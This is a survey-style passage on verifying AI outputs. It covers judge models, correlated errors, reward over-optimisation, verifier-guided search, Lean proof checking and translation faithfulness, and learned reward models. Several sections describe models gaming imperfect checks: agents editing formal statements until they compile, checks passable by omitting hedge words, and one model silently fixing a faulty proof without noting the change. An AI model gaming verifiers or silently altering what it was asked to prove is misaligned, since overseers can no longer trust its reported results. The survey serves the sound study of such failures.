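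A model's verdicts on its own work can still contain useful information. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on its own verdicts on knights-and-knaves puzzles, which raised its accuracy from 31.0% to at most 44.8%. Training on verdicts from the answer key raised it to 53.3%. For the 12B model, several rounds of feedback and revision brought accuracy to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with the answer key.

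### Recognising a fact without recalling it

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) complicates the result on factual questions. It taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. Enough training on the facts usually closed this gap, but training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the ability to produce the answers faded faster than the ability to recognise them.

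They found a similar pattern with real facts. GPT-5.4, at low reasoning effort, gave the right score for about half of a sample of NBA games from around 2013. When asked to check proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

The two studies probably disagree partly because they obtained their wrong answers in different ways. Davidson and colleagues altered correct scores, while Song and colleagues used each model's own mistakes. A model that recalls a score incorrectly may well accept the same score when asked to check it. Song and colleagues' setup more closely matches a system that chooses among a model's own answers, although their models are older.

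Verifiers make a different error when a fact changes. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to an invented fact and continued training, the models began to give the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. Frontier models showed traces of this error on the weekly Billboard music chart. They were less likely to reject a song if it had held the given position in a neighbouring week than if it was another song from the top ten. If many of the wrong answers a verifier accepts were correct at some other date, a changed fact is a likely cause, and the verifier needs access to a dated source.

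### Hard problems and strong generators

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

On harder problems, the verifiers accepted fewer of the correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no consistent trend. They probably accepted fewer correct answers because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results, so they reject a correct answer when their own solution is wrong. Another language model read the verifiers' reasoning and found such a mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, so most of them still need another explanation.

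The strength of the generator mainly affected how many wrong answers the verifier accepted. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Unit tests and reward models show the same pattern. In the written mathematics solutions, weak models often contradicted themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong models more often made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

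A better problem-solver is usually a better verifier, but the benefit depends on the problem. At medium difficulty, the correlation between solving ability and verifying ability was above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% however capable the verifier was, and on hard problems in the other two subjects it hardly improved. Using GPT-4o instead of Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier also helped little when the generator was strong.

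These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the thresholds will have moved. A developer can test a current verifier for the same cause by having it solve the pilot's problems without seeing any candidates. If the correct candidates it rejects are mostly for problems it got wrong, it is probably judging by re-solving. It then needs to be a better solver or have a way to check candidates without finding the answer itself.

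### Errors that judges share

A second judge helps only if it is right where the first one is wrong. In the MATH-500 data, eight judges accepted an average of 50.7% of the 11,015 wrong answers. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. If each judge had accepted wrong answers independently at the average rate, that share would have been only about 15%.

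In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared mistakes on a much larger scale. One of their data sets contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random.

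Part of that difference may come from the questions. If one wrong option attracts 70% of the mistakes and the others attract 20% and 10%, two models that err independently will agree 54% of the time when both are wrong. The effect for a developer is the same, because both judges accept a tempting wrong answer.

Using judges from different developers is only a partial remedy. In these data, two models from the same developer agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than two models from different developers, after adjusting for accuracy. A one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised agreement by more than 5 points. So the most accurate judges, which are the natural choice, tend to make the most similar mistakes.

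Judges with very different designs can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges with two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted verdict without writing reasoning. The comparison used 5,003 judgements with human labels. Where the decision model Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same vendors also repeated these errors.

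Some of these may not be errors. Most of the judgements were ratings on a scale, and on those the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that noisy labels, or unwritten conventions that the raters followed, could produce this pattern.

In a pilot, a developer can look for shared errors by counting how many judges accept each wrong candidate. If the errors are independent, most counts will be near the average. If many counts are close to the total number of judges and others are close to zero, the judges tend to make the same errors, and more calls to them may add little.

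### Models that favour their own work

Shared mistakes can make a judge look biased towards models like itself. Suppose a judge marks 100 questions using its own answers as the key, and 80 of its answers are right. A weaker model gets 60 of those 80 questions right and every other question wrong. It gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 of the other 20, so it receives 72 marks instead of 60. A stronger model gets 90 questions right, including all of the judge's 80, and repeats the judge's mistake on six of the ten it gets wrong, so it receives 86 marks instead of 90.

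When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, the judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own provider, and underrated more accurate ones.

A judge may also prefer its own way of writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* by fine-tuning models to tell their own summaries from those of other writers. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

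In a pilot, a developer can separate the two causes by collecting pairs of solutions that reach the same wrong answer, one written by the judge's own model and one by another model. If the judge accepts both equally often, the problem is the shared mistake. If it accepts its own model's solutions more often, the writing is probably affecting its verdicts, and using a different model as the judge may help. Verifiers can also respond to length, formatting, a confident tone and other features that are poor guides to correctness.

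### Selection seeks out the verifier's mistakes

Even random errors become a problem when a system picks the candidate with the highest score. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and follow the same bell curve. The highest of 100 scores will be about 3.5 standard deviations of quality above average. On average, half of that is quality and half is error, so the score overstates the winner's quality by about 1.8 standard deviations.

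Selection still improves quality in this example, but it can do harm when wrong candidates' scores have the wider spread.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this effect, known as over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and used the smaller ones to select answers. As selection became stronger, the small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and could then fall. For best-of-n, they fitted the large model's score, measured from its starting level, with

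d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers from the generator's usual output, and α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Since d grows slowly with the number of candidates n, the score can also decline slowly. If it peaks at 100 candidates, then under the formula it returns to its starting level at about five million.

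Repeated training on a model's own choices is also a form of selection. When Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models on solutions the models themselves had approved, the generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. For the 7B model, coverage with a few samples rose but coverage with many samples fell. Song and colleagues suggest that training removed rare correct answers because the model failed to recognise them.

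Over-optimisation shows in a pilot when the winning candidate's score keeps rising with N but its accuracy levels off or falls.

### Search that discards every good path

Verifier-guided search uses the verifier throughout generation, whereas best-of-N uses it only once, at the end. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tests a version in which the generator writes several possible next steps for each partial solution. The search keeps the partial solutions that the verifier scores highest, discards the rest, and repeats the process until the solutions are complete.

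The experiments used two 7B generators with two kinds of verifier. An outcome value model predicts whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and a process reward model predicts whether each step is correct. The table shows coverage with search minus coverage with repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on the five difficulty levels of MATH.

| Verifier and number of complete solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
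|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Search is clearly better with one solution but worse at every difficulty level with 32, and the loss is generally larger on harder problems. Search had an advantage in this comparison, because it generated eight candidate steps for every path it kept and so wrote much more text per solution. The losses were even larger on problems from a difficulty level that the verifier had not seen in training.

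To find the cause, Yu and colleagues took the partial solutions available at each step of the search with the outcome value model and had the generator complete each one several times. They called a partial solution valid if any of its completions reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, at least one step had valid partial solutions but the verifier kept none of them. When the generator produced more candidates per step, more problems had a valid one available, but the verifier got barely better at keeping one and sometimes got worse.

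These figures measure coverage, so they exclude mistakes in choosing among the finished solutions. They also come from small models, and a better verifier would discard fewer valid paths. But in any search of this kind, one bad early choice can remove every path to the answer, which can't happen with repeated sampling.

A developer can run the same check by completing a sample of the partial solutions the search discarded. If many of them reach the right answer, the search is relying too heavily on the verifier, and keeping more paths or going back to repeated sampling may work better.

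### Small errors over many steps

A verifier can be good at every step and still fail over a long solution. If a search has a 98% chance of keeping a valid path at each step, and the steps are independent, it has only a 36% chance of still having a valid path after 50 steps. In a pilot, the sign of this problem is that success falls as solutions get longer, even among problems that the generator solves equally often without the verifier.

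*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for systems that choose each new piece of text at random, with probability proportional to the generator's probability times the verifier's value for the extended text. The value is an estimate of how good the finished text will be on average if the generator continues from there. If the values are exact, this procedure gives the intended mix of outputs.

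In the first example, the generator writes strings of the letters a, b and c at random, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c. The letters a and b should be equally common in acceptable strings. If the verifier overrates every partial string that ends in a by 10%, the system chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. In a string of 100 letters, that adds about two extra a's, which is less than the normal variation of about five. In 10,000 letters it adds about 238, while the normal variation is only about 50. Every string is still acceptable, so the error here only changes how often each one appears.

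In the second example, the generator writes zeros and ones with equal probability, and the target is a mix with 73% ones. The verifier's values are right but arrive one digit late. They don't reflect the digit just added, so both options for the next digit always get the same value. The verifier has no effect on the choice, and the system writes 50% ones, even though the verifier's value one step later shows whether the last digit was a good choice.

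Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called VGB, uses this late information by letting the system delete the last piece of text. At each step, the system leaves the text unchanged with probability one half. Otherwise, it either adds a piece or deletes the last one, choosing among the possible moves in proportion to their weights. The weight for adding a piece is, as before, the generator's probability for that piece times the value of the extended text. The weight for deleting the last piece is the value of the current text.

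In the second example, when the system moves from a point in the middle of a string, it deletes a one with probability 41% and a zero with probability 65%. Zeros therefore survive less often, even though the verifier did not influence whether the system wrote a zero or a one. The method extends a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989.

The main guarantee assumes that the estimated value of every partial text is within a fixed factor of the true value and that the scores of finished texts are exact. The distribution of finished outputs then comes as close as desired to the target, and errors don't build up with length. But the system backtracks often, because with exact values it is as likely to delete a piece as to add one. The total work for a text of H pieces grows roughly as H³, or H² with a modification.

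Both assumptions are demanding. If a verifier gives a valid path a value close to zero, as the ones in Yu and colleagues' searches may have done, its values are not within any reasonable factor of the truth. Exact final scores are available when a reliable program can check the result, but if the final check can err, the limit set by false positives applies again. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee that doesn't need exact final scores and requires values to be accurate enough only on average over the target outputs. Under this guarantee, VGB produces most of the typical target outputs with a probability not far below the intended one, but the bound on the work grows as H⁵.

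The experiments with VGB are small. In one, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a simple Python function, and both VGB and the method without backtracking had exact scores for the finished tests. The lengths of VGB's test cases were closer to the target distribution, with an error of 70 compared with 92, a difference of about two standard errors. The share of distinct test cases was almost the same, at 37.4% and 37.0%. VGB needed more computation than the simpler method on most tasks.

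## Checking answers with programs and formal proofs

A model that checks an answer in words can make mistakes or be misled by confident writing. A program that runs the same check avoids both problems, but only when correctness depends only on conditions it can evaluate from the question and the answer.

In the pencil problem, where three pencils cost $2, a program can check a proposed price for 18 pencils by testing whether price/18 = 2/3. It accepts $12 and rejects $27. But someone has to write that equation first, which is most of the work of solving the problem.

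| Check | What it needs | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A formal statement | The statement follows from the axioms |
| Condition check, such as substituting values into a 3SAT formula | Conditions a program can evaluate | The answer meets every condition |
| Unit tests | Inputs with expected outputs | The program is right on those inputs |
| Property test | A rule linking inputs to outputs | The program kept the rule on the inputs tried |
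| Format or syntax check | A required form | The answer has that form |

A property test needs no expected outputs. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, it can generate thousands of random lists and check that each output is in its list and that no element is larger than the output.

Proof checkers, and programs that check every condition a correct answer must meet, can come close to a perfect verifier. The other checks can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right.

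### How Lean checks a proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a person or a model writes the statement and the proof as code, and a program called the kernel checks every step. Whoever writes the proof can leave a gap with the keyword `sorry` or add an extra axiom, so a user also has to check that the proof relies on neither.

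If the formal statement is right, the false positive rate is close to zero and every complete, valid proof passes. The success rate of accept-or-reject selection then equals coverage, no matter how many proofs the system samples.

The kernel can have bugs, though. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns sequences of whole numbers. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel accepted the proof because it failed to check one part of certain data types. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug.

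Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile. He knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura still recommends them, because the false proof had to exploit two separate bugs. Requiring two bugs gives less protection against a system that tries thousands of proofs, since it may find such a pair by chance.

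Lean's developers fixed the bug within about an hour of the report. In October they added four more kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that its checking method is consistent. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, so a second check takes little time.

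### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates translation errors with a standard theorem, which says that every continuous function f on a non-empty compact set K has a maximum. (A compact set of real numbers is one that is closed and bounded.) The conclusion is:

there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x)

Suppose a translator swaps the two halves:

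for every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x)

This version has a one-line proof in Lean:

```
theorem swapped {K : Set ℝ} {f : ℝ → ℝ} :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x :=
  fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_refl (f y)⟩
```

The last line sets x equal to y and uses f(y) ≤ f(y). The proof is valid, but it does not show that f has a maximum. The statement it proves is true even for f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where f has no maximum.

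Another faulty translation leaves out the word "non-empty". That version is false when K is empty, so the system wastes its attempts to prove it. Translations that make a theorem too weak are more dangerous because the system can prove them and report success. Contradictory assumptions have the same effect, since any statement can be proved from them.

Some errors in formal translations are hard to see. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent translate into Lean a textbook statement that a non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks the same, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every assumption but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of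 10.

### How mathematicians checked the AI proofs of late 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of AI-written mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. That proof came with a Lean version, but some of the others did not, and almost no human had yet understood any of them.

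According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the collection had 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. But Lean code does not always cover a paper's main result. According to a passage from the same post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the main theorem. In the Lean code for one paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the main theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main theorems.

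OpenAI's December papers on four-dimensional spheres have a similar gap. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample to the smooth Poincaré conjecture, while the papers claim infinitely many.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had a more thorough check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it as 17 million lines of Lean code, written with Claude. As Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes, there was no human-readable paper. Within a day, volunteers had worked through the four questions in the Xena post, and Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their answers:

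- **Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean?** Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and produced the same exported proof.
- **Does the code prove that statement?** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched it.
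- **Could the proof exploit a bug in the checker?** Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the exported proof. The export was plain data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

Programs can do nearly all the work for the last three questions, but the first needs people who understand the subject. The first question was easy here because the statement was short and already in the library. Developers verifying new software usually have no vetted statement to start from.

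A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof published with it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to turn a faulty proof into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, and the proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the correction, and Lean accepted the result.

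They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. In one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but readers have to check the paper's argument separately, which matters for a system whose output is the written proof.

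Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving ambiguity in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often translation fails in practice.

### How often automatic translation goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested translation into Lean on 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two model judges accepted translations of only 57.7% of the statements as faithful. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and confirmed errors in 54. So at least 24% of the statements had a translation that compiled but differed in meaning from the original.

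Giving GPT-5.2 compiler feedback, with no other tools, raised the number of translations that compiled but failed the judges from 9 to 76. Without any tools, 54 translations compiled and the judges accepted 45 of them. With compiler feedback, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. An agent that keeps editing until the error messages stop can change the meaning of the statement it is translating. Across all the versions with feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of translations from runs of one or two steps and 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps, although harder statements probably take more steps, which could explain part of the drop.

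Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the statements with no tools and one attempt per statement, and GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83.3% of each model's translations. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 rejected translations and classified only 4 as real errors. They attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes in GPT-5.2's judging.

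As generators improve, a smaller share of any fixed judge's rejections is justified. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of bad translations and 10% of good ones. If 30% of translations are bad, 79% of its rejections are justified, but if only 1% are bad, 8% are. The newer models' true error rate is unknown, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the models may have seen the public textbooks in training. Opus 5.5 also helped review its own translations.

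Other studies found errors in older translations. In a pilot for *The Faithfulness Gap*, 19% of automatic translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that a popular benchmark contained 16 problems that nobody could prove as written, some because of missing brackets.

Lean can help to find such errors. If a statement has two different translations, a system can try to prove that each implies the other. Zhang and colleagues proved this for 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations. The search found no proof for the other 70, but those pairs may still be equivalent. Equivalent translations can also share a mistake. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) uses programs to look for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions, but finding many defects still requires someone who understands the statement.

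### Tests written by models

Most programming requests come without a formal specification or a full set of tests. A model can write tests, but it may get the expected outputs wrong.

*CodeT*, a 2022 paper from Microsoft, runs every candidate program on every generated test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass, and the system submits a program from the highest-scoring group.

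Here is an invented example for the function that returns the largest number. The last test is wrong.

| Programs | [3, 9, 4] → 9 | [7] → 7 | [−5, −2] → −2 | [2, 8] → 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct ones | pass | pass | pass | fail | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Two that start the maximum at zero | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| One that returns the first number | fail | pass | fail | pass | 1 × 2 = 2 |

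The correct programs win despite the faulty test. But if four programs had started at zero, their group would have scored 8 and won. The method therefore fails when enough programs make the same mistake. On HumanEval, CodeT raised the accuracy of an early OpenAI model from 47.0% to 65.8%.

CodeMonkeys, a system that Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues presented in 2025, applies generated tests to real software issues. The model writes a test script alongside each code change and revises both after running them. The system then runs the generated tests on the candidate changes, keeps the three that pass the most, and has a model write further tests to choose among them. It resolved 57.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, while a perfect selector would have resolved 69.8% with the same candidates. When the researchers used CodeMonkeys' selection method to choose among changes from several leading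 systems, it resolved 66.2%, more than any of those systems alone.

R2E-Gym, by Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), combines generated tests with a model that scores each agent run without executing the code. The model picks a shortlist and the tests rank it. On the same benchmark, their 32-billion-parameter agent resolved 34.4% of issues in one attempt. When either verifier alone was used to select among many runs, the rate levelled off at 42–43%, but using both raised it to 51%. Generated tests often give the same result for good and bad changes, while style can affect the model's scores.

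These scores are low by current standards, but the reason for combining verifiers still holds. On the harder HumanEval tasks, false positives limited Llama 3.1 8B to about 37% accuracy. If the system had also required approval from a judge that accepts 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, independently of the tests, the limit would have been 73%. The real gain is probably smaller, because wrong programs that pass tests tend to have subtle bugs that a judge also misses.

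### Learning checks from labelled answers

Each generated test applies to a single problem. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) instead has a language model use labelled outputs, like those from a pilot, to write a small set of Python checks for a whole task.

The model starts by proposing up to three sets of checks. The system runs each on the labelled outputs and chooses the set with the highest value of

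F1 + α√(ln(1 + T)/(1 + v)) − β × (number of checks) + γ × (feasibility)

F1 measures how well the verdicts match the labels. The square-root term favours sets that the search has rarely revised. In this term, T is the total number of revisions so far and v is the number of revisions to this set. Feasibility is 1 if the checks accept more than half of the correct outputs and reject more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. The weights α, β and γ are tuned for each task.

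The model then receives up to ten wrongly accepted outputs and up to ten wrongly rejected ones, diagnoses the faults, and writes up to three revised sets of checks. After 20 rounds, the system returns the set with the best F1, breaking ties in favour of fewer checks. The final sets had one to six checks.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used GPT-4.1's outputs on 60 AIME problems, 182 programming problems (LiveCodeBench), 240 travel-booking tasks that require calls to outside services (ComplexFuncBench) and 300 tasks with precise instructions (IFBench). They then applied the checks unchanged to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's outputs on the same problems. Five models took turns writing the checks, and the table gives some of their F1 scores.

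| Task | Checks written by | First set | Final set | Final set, Gemini outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | GPT-5.4 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5.4 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 37.8 | 41.2 |
| ComplexFuncBench | GPT-5.4 | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| ComplexFuncBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| IFBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |
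| IFBench | GPT-5.4 mini | 25.7 | 39.5 | 41.5 |

The largest gain was 55.0 points, for GPT-5.4 on ComplexFuncBench, but some of the gains mean little. The scores are consistent with an average of the F1 for accepting correct outputs and the F1 for rejecting wrong ones. If a share b of outputs is correct, accepting everything scores b/(1 + b) and rejecting everything scores (1 − b)/(2 − b). GPT-4.1 solved 34.7% of the IFBench tasks, so these scores would be 25.7 and 39.5. GPT-5.4 mini's checks started at 25.7 and ended at 39.5, so the 13.8-point gain probably came from switching from accepting everything to rejecting everything.

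The checks that transferred best were those that test what the task requires. Gemini 3.1 Pro's IFBench checks count words, sentences and keywords in the way the instructions specify, so they apply to any generator. GPT-5.4's LiveCodeBench checks test whether the code parses and has the required function name, but one of them looks for comments containing words such as "maybe" or "probably". A generator could pass that check by leaving out such comments.

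Transfer was worst on ComplexFuncBench, where the score of GPT-5.4's checks fell from 85.1 to 49.7. A verifier that rejected everything would score 49.7 if Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had completed only three of the 240 tasks. Four of the five first sets had the same score, which suggests this happened. With so few correct outputs, the test provides little evidence about whether the checks transfer.

All of these results use the problems on which the system developed the checks, so they show that the checks transfer to a second generator but don't test whether they transfer to new problems.

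The AIME result needs particular caution because one check in the best set compares the candidate's answer with a "reference answer" that a language model probably produced by solving the problem itself. This model extracts the fields the checks need before they run, and its prompt includes the problem and the candidate but no answer key. If it did solve the problem, the Python check is mostly a comparison with another model's answer and inherits that model's mistakes.

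Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also let GPT-4.1 call the best checks as tools before answering. Its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench, from 36.7% to 43.3% on AIME, from 39.0% to 42.9% on LiveCodeBench, and from 61.7% to 63.3% on ComplexFuncBench. The AIME gain is four problems out of 60, and some of it may come from the reference answers.

### What to check by program and what to leave to a model

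Suppose an agent has to find a direct flight under $300 and write a polite message to the traveller. A developer can divide the checking as follows:

1. List the conditions a correct answer must meet, and mark those that a program can evaluate without an answer key. The price, date and number of stops qualify, but politeness doesn't.
2. Check the marked conditions by program, using the original data. The program should read the price from the airline's response, because the agent's message may misstate it.
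3. If the whole requirement can be stated formally, settle the statement before generating any proofs. Have someone who knows the subject read it, and search for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. Don't let the system change the statement to make a proof succeed.
4. Where a program can only test examples, use it to discard failures and let a model rank the rest. Tests that a model wrote can be wrong, so treat a failure on one of them as evidence against a candidate and not as proof.
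5. Leave questions of meaning and quality to a model, such as whether the message is polite or whether a formal statement matches the request. If a model extracts values for a program to check, count its mistakes as part of the verifier's error rate.
6. Measure each check separately on the pilot, then on new problems and a second generator. Compare the results with accepting everything and rejecting everything. If a check often rejects correct answers, repair it or use it only for ranking.

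## Training a model to verify

When no program can decide whether an answer is correct, a developer can train a model to judge it. Most designs since 2021 fix a weakness in an earlier one.

### Scoring finished solutions

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and built an outcome verifier for it. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 problems and had it write 100 solutions to each one. They labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the answer key, and trained a second model on these labels to predict the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, the system sampled 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one with the highest predicted probability.

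Cobbe and colleagues found that, with enough training data, adding a verifier helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. With little data it didn't help, probably because the verifier memorised the correct answers. Training it to predict correctness after every token, rather than only at the end, reduced this problem. A large generator with a small verifier did better than a small generator with a large verifier, so they suspected that the verifier relied on rough cues instead of checking the reasoning. Accuracy fell when the verifier chose among more than 400 candidate solutions, an early case of over-optimisation.

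The labels have a flaw too, because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Suppose the task is to find, with proof, the largest number that divides p² − 1 for every prime p greater than 3, and a model writes:

1. p² − 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1).
2. Since p is odd, both factors are even, so 8 divides their product.
3. Since 3 does not divide p, it divides one of the two factors.
4. So 24 divides p² − 1 for every such p.
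5. For p = 5, p² − 1 = 24, so no larger number works. The answer is 24.

The answer is right, but step 2 has a gap. The product of two even numbers isn't always a multiple of 8 (for example, 2 × 6 = 12). The missing argument is that p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4. Cobbe and colleagues' method would label this solution correct, and a verifier can't learn from such labels to score it below a complete proof.

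### Scoring each step

In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a process verifier on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. It solved 78% of a representative sample of MATH problems and clearly beat an outcome verifier. According to a reader's notes on the paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers gave them incorrect solutions that the current verifier rated highly, so that the labels would correct its mistakes. According to the same notes, the two verifiers were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labelling steps.

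A process verifier has to combine its step scores to rank whole solutions. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct. This rule favours short solutions, because every extra step lowers the product.

Human labels depend on the standard that annotators apply. For *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators looked for the first step that was incorrect or that made the right solution unreachable unless revised. Every earlier step counted as correct and every later one as incorrect. Under this rule, an annotator who objects to step 2 of the p² − 1 proof also marks step 3 as wrong, although step 3 is sound. An annotator who asks only whether each claim is true marks all five steps as correct.

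*Math-Shepherd* (2023) removed the need for annotators. As *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the method, the generator completes each partial solution several times, and the share of completions that reach the correct answer becomes the label of the latest step. Some labels are wrong by chance. If the generator succeeds from a sound step 10% of the time, eight completions will all fail 43% of the time, giving that step a label of zero. Other errors arise because the label measures whether this generator can still reach the answer, rather than whether the step is sound. Completions from the faulty step 2 would reach 24 about as often as those from a sound version, so the label wouldn't reveal the gap. The method also needs a known final answer, which many proofs don't have.

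Reinforcement learning on these labels raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Using the verifier to choose among several answers raised these scores to 89.1% and 43.5%. But *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in the two benchmarks and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step.

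### Writing out the check

A conventional reward model gives its score without writing any working. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, kept the language model's ability to write. Their simplest version reads the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability that the next token is "Yes". A second version first writes a check of the solution. Each check can contain mistakes, so the system usually writes 32 and averages the probability of "Yes":

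score = (1/32) Σ P("Yes" | problem, solution, check i)

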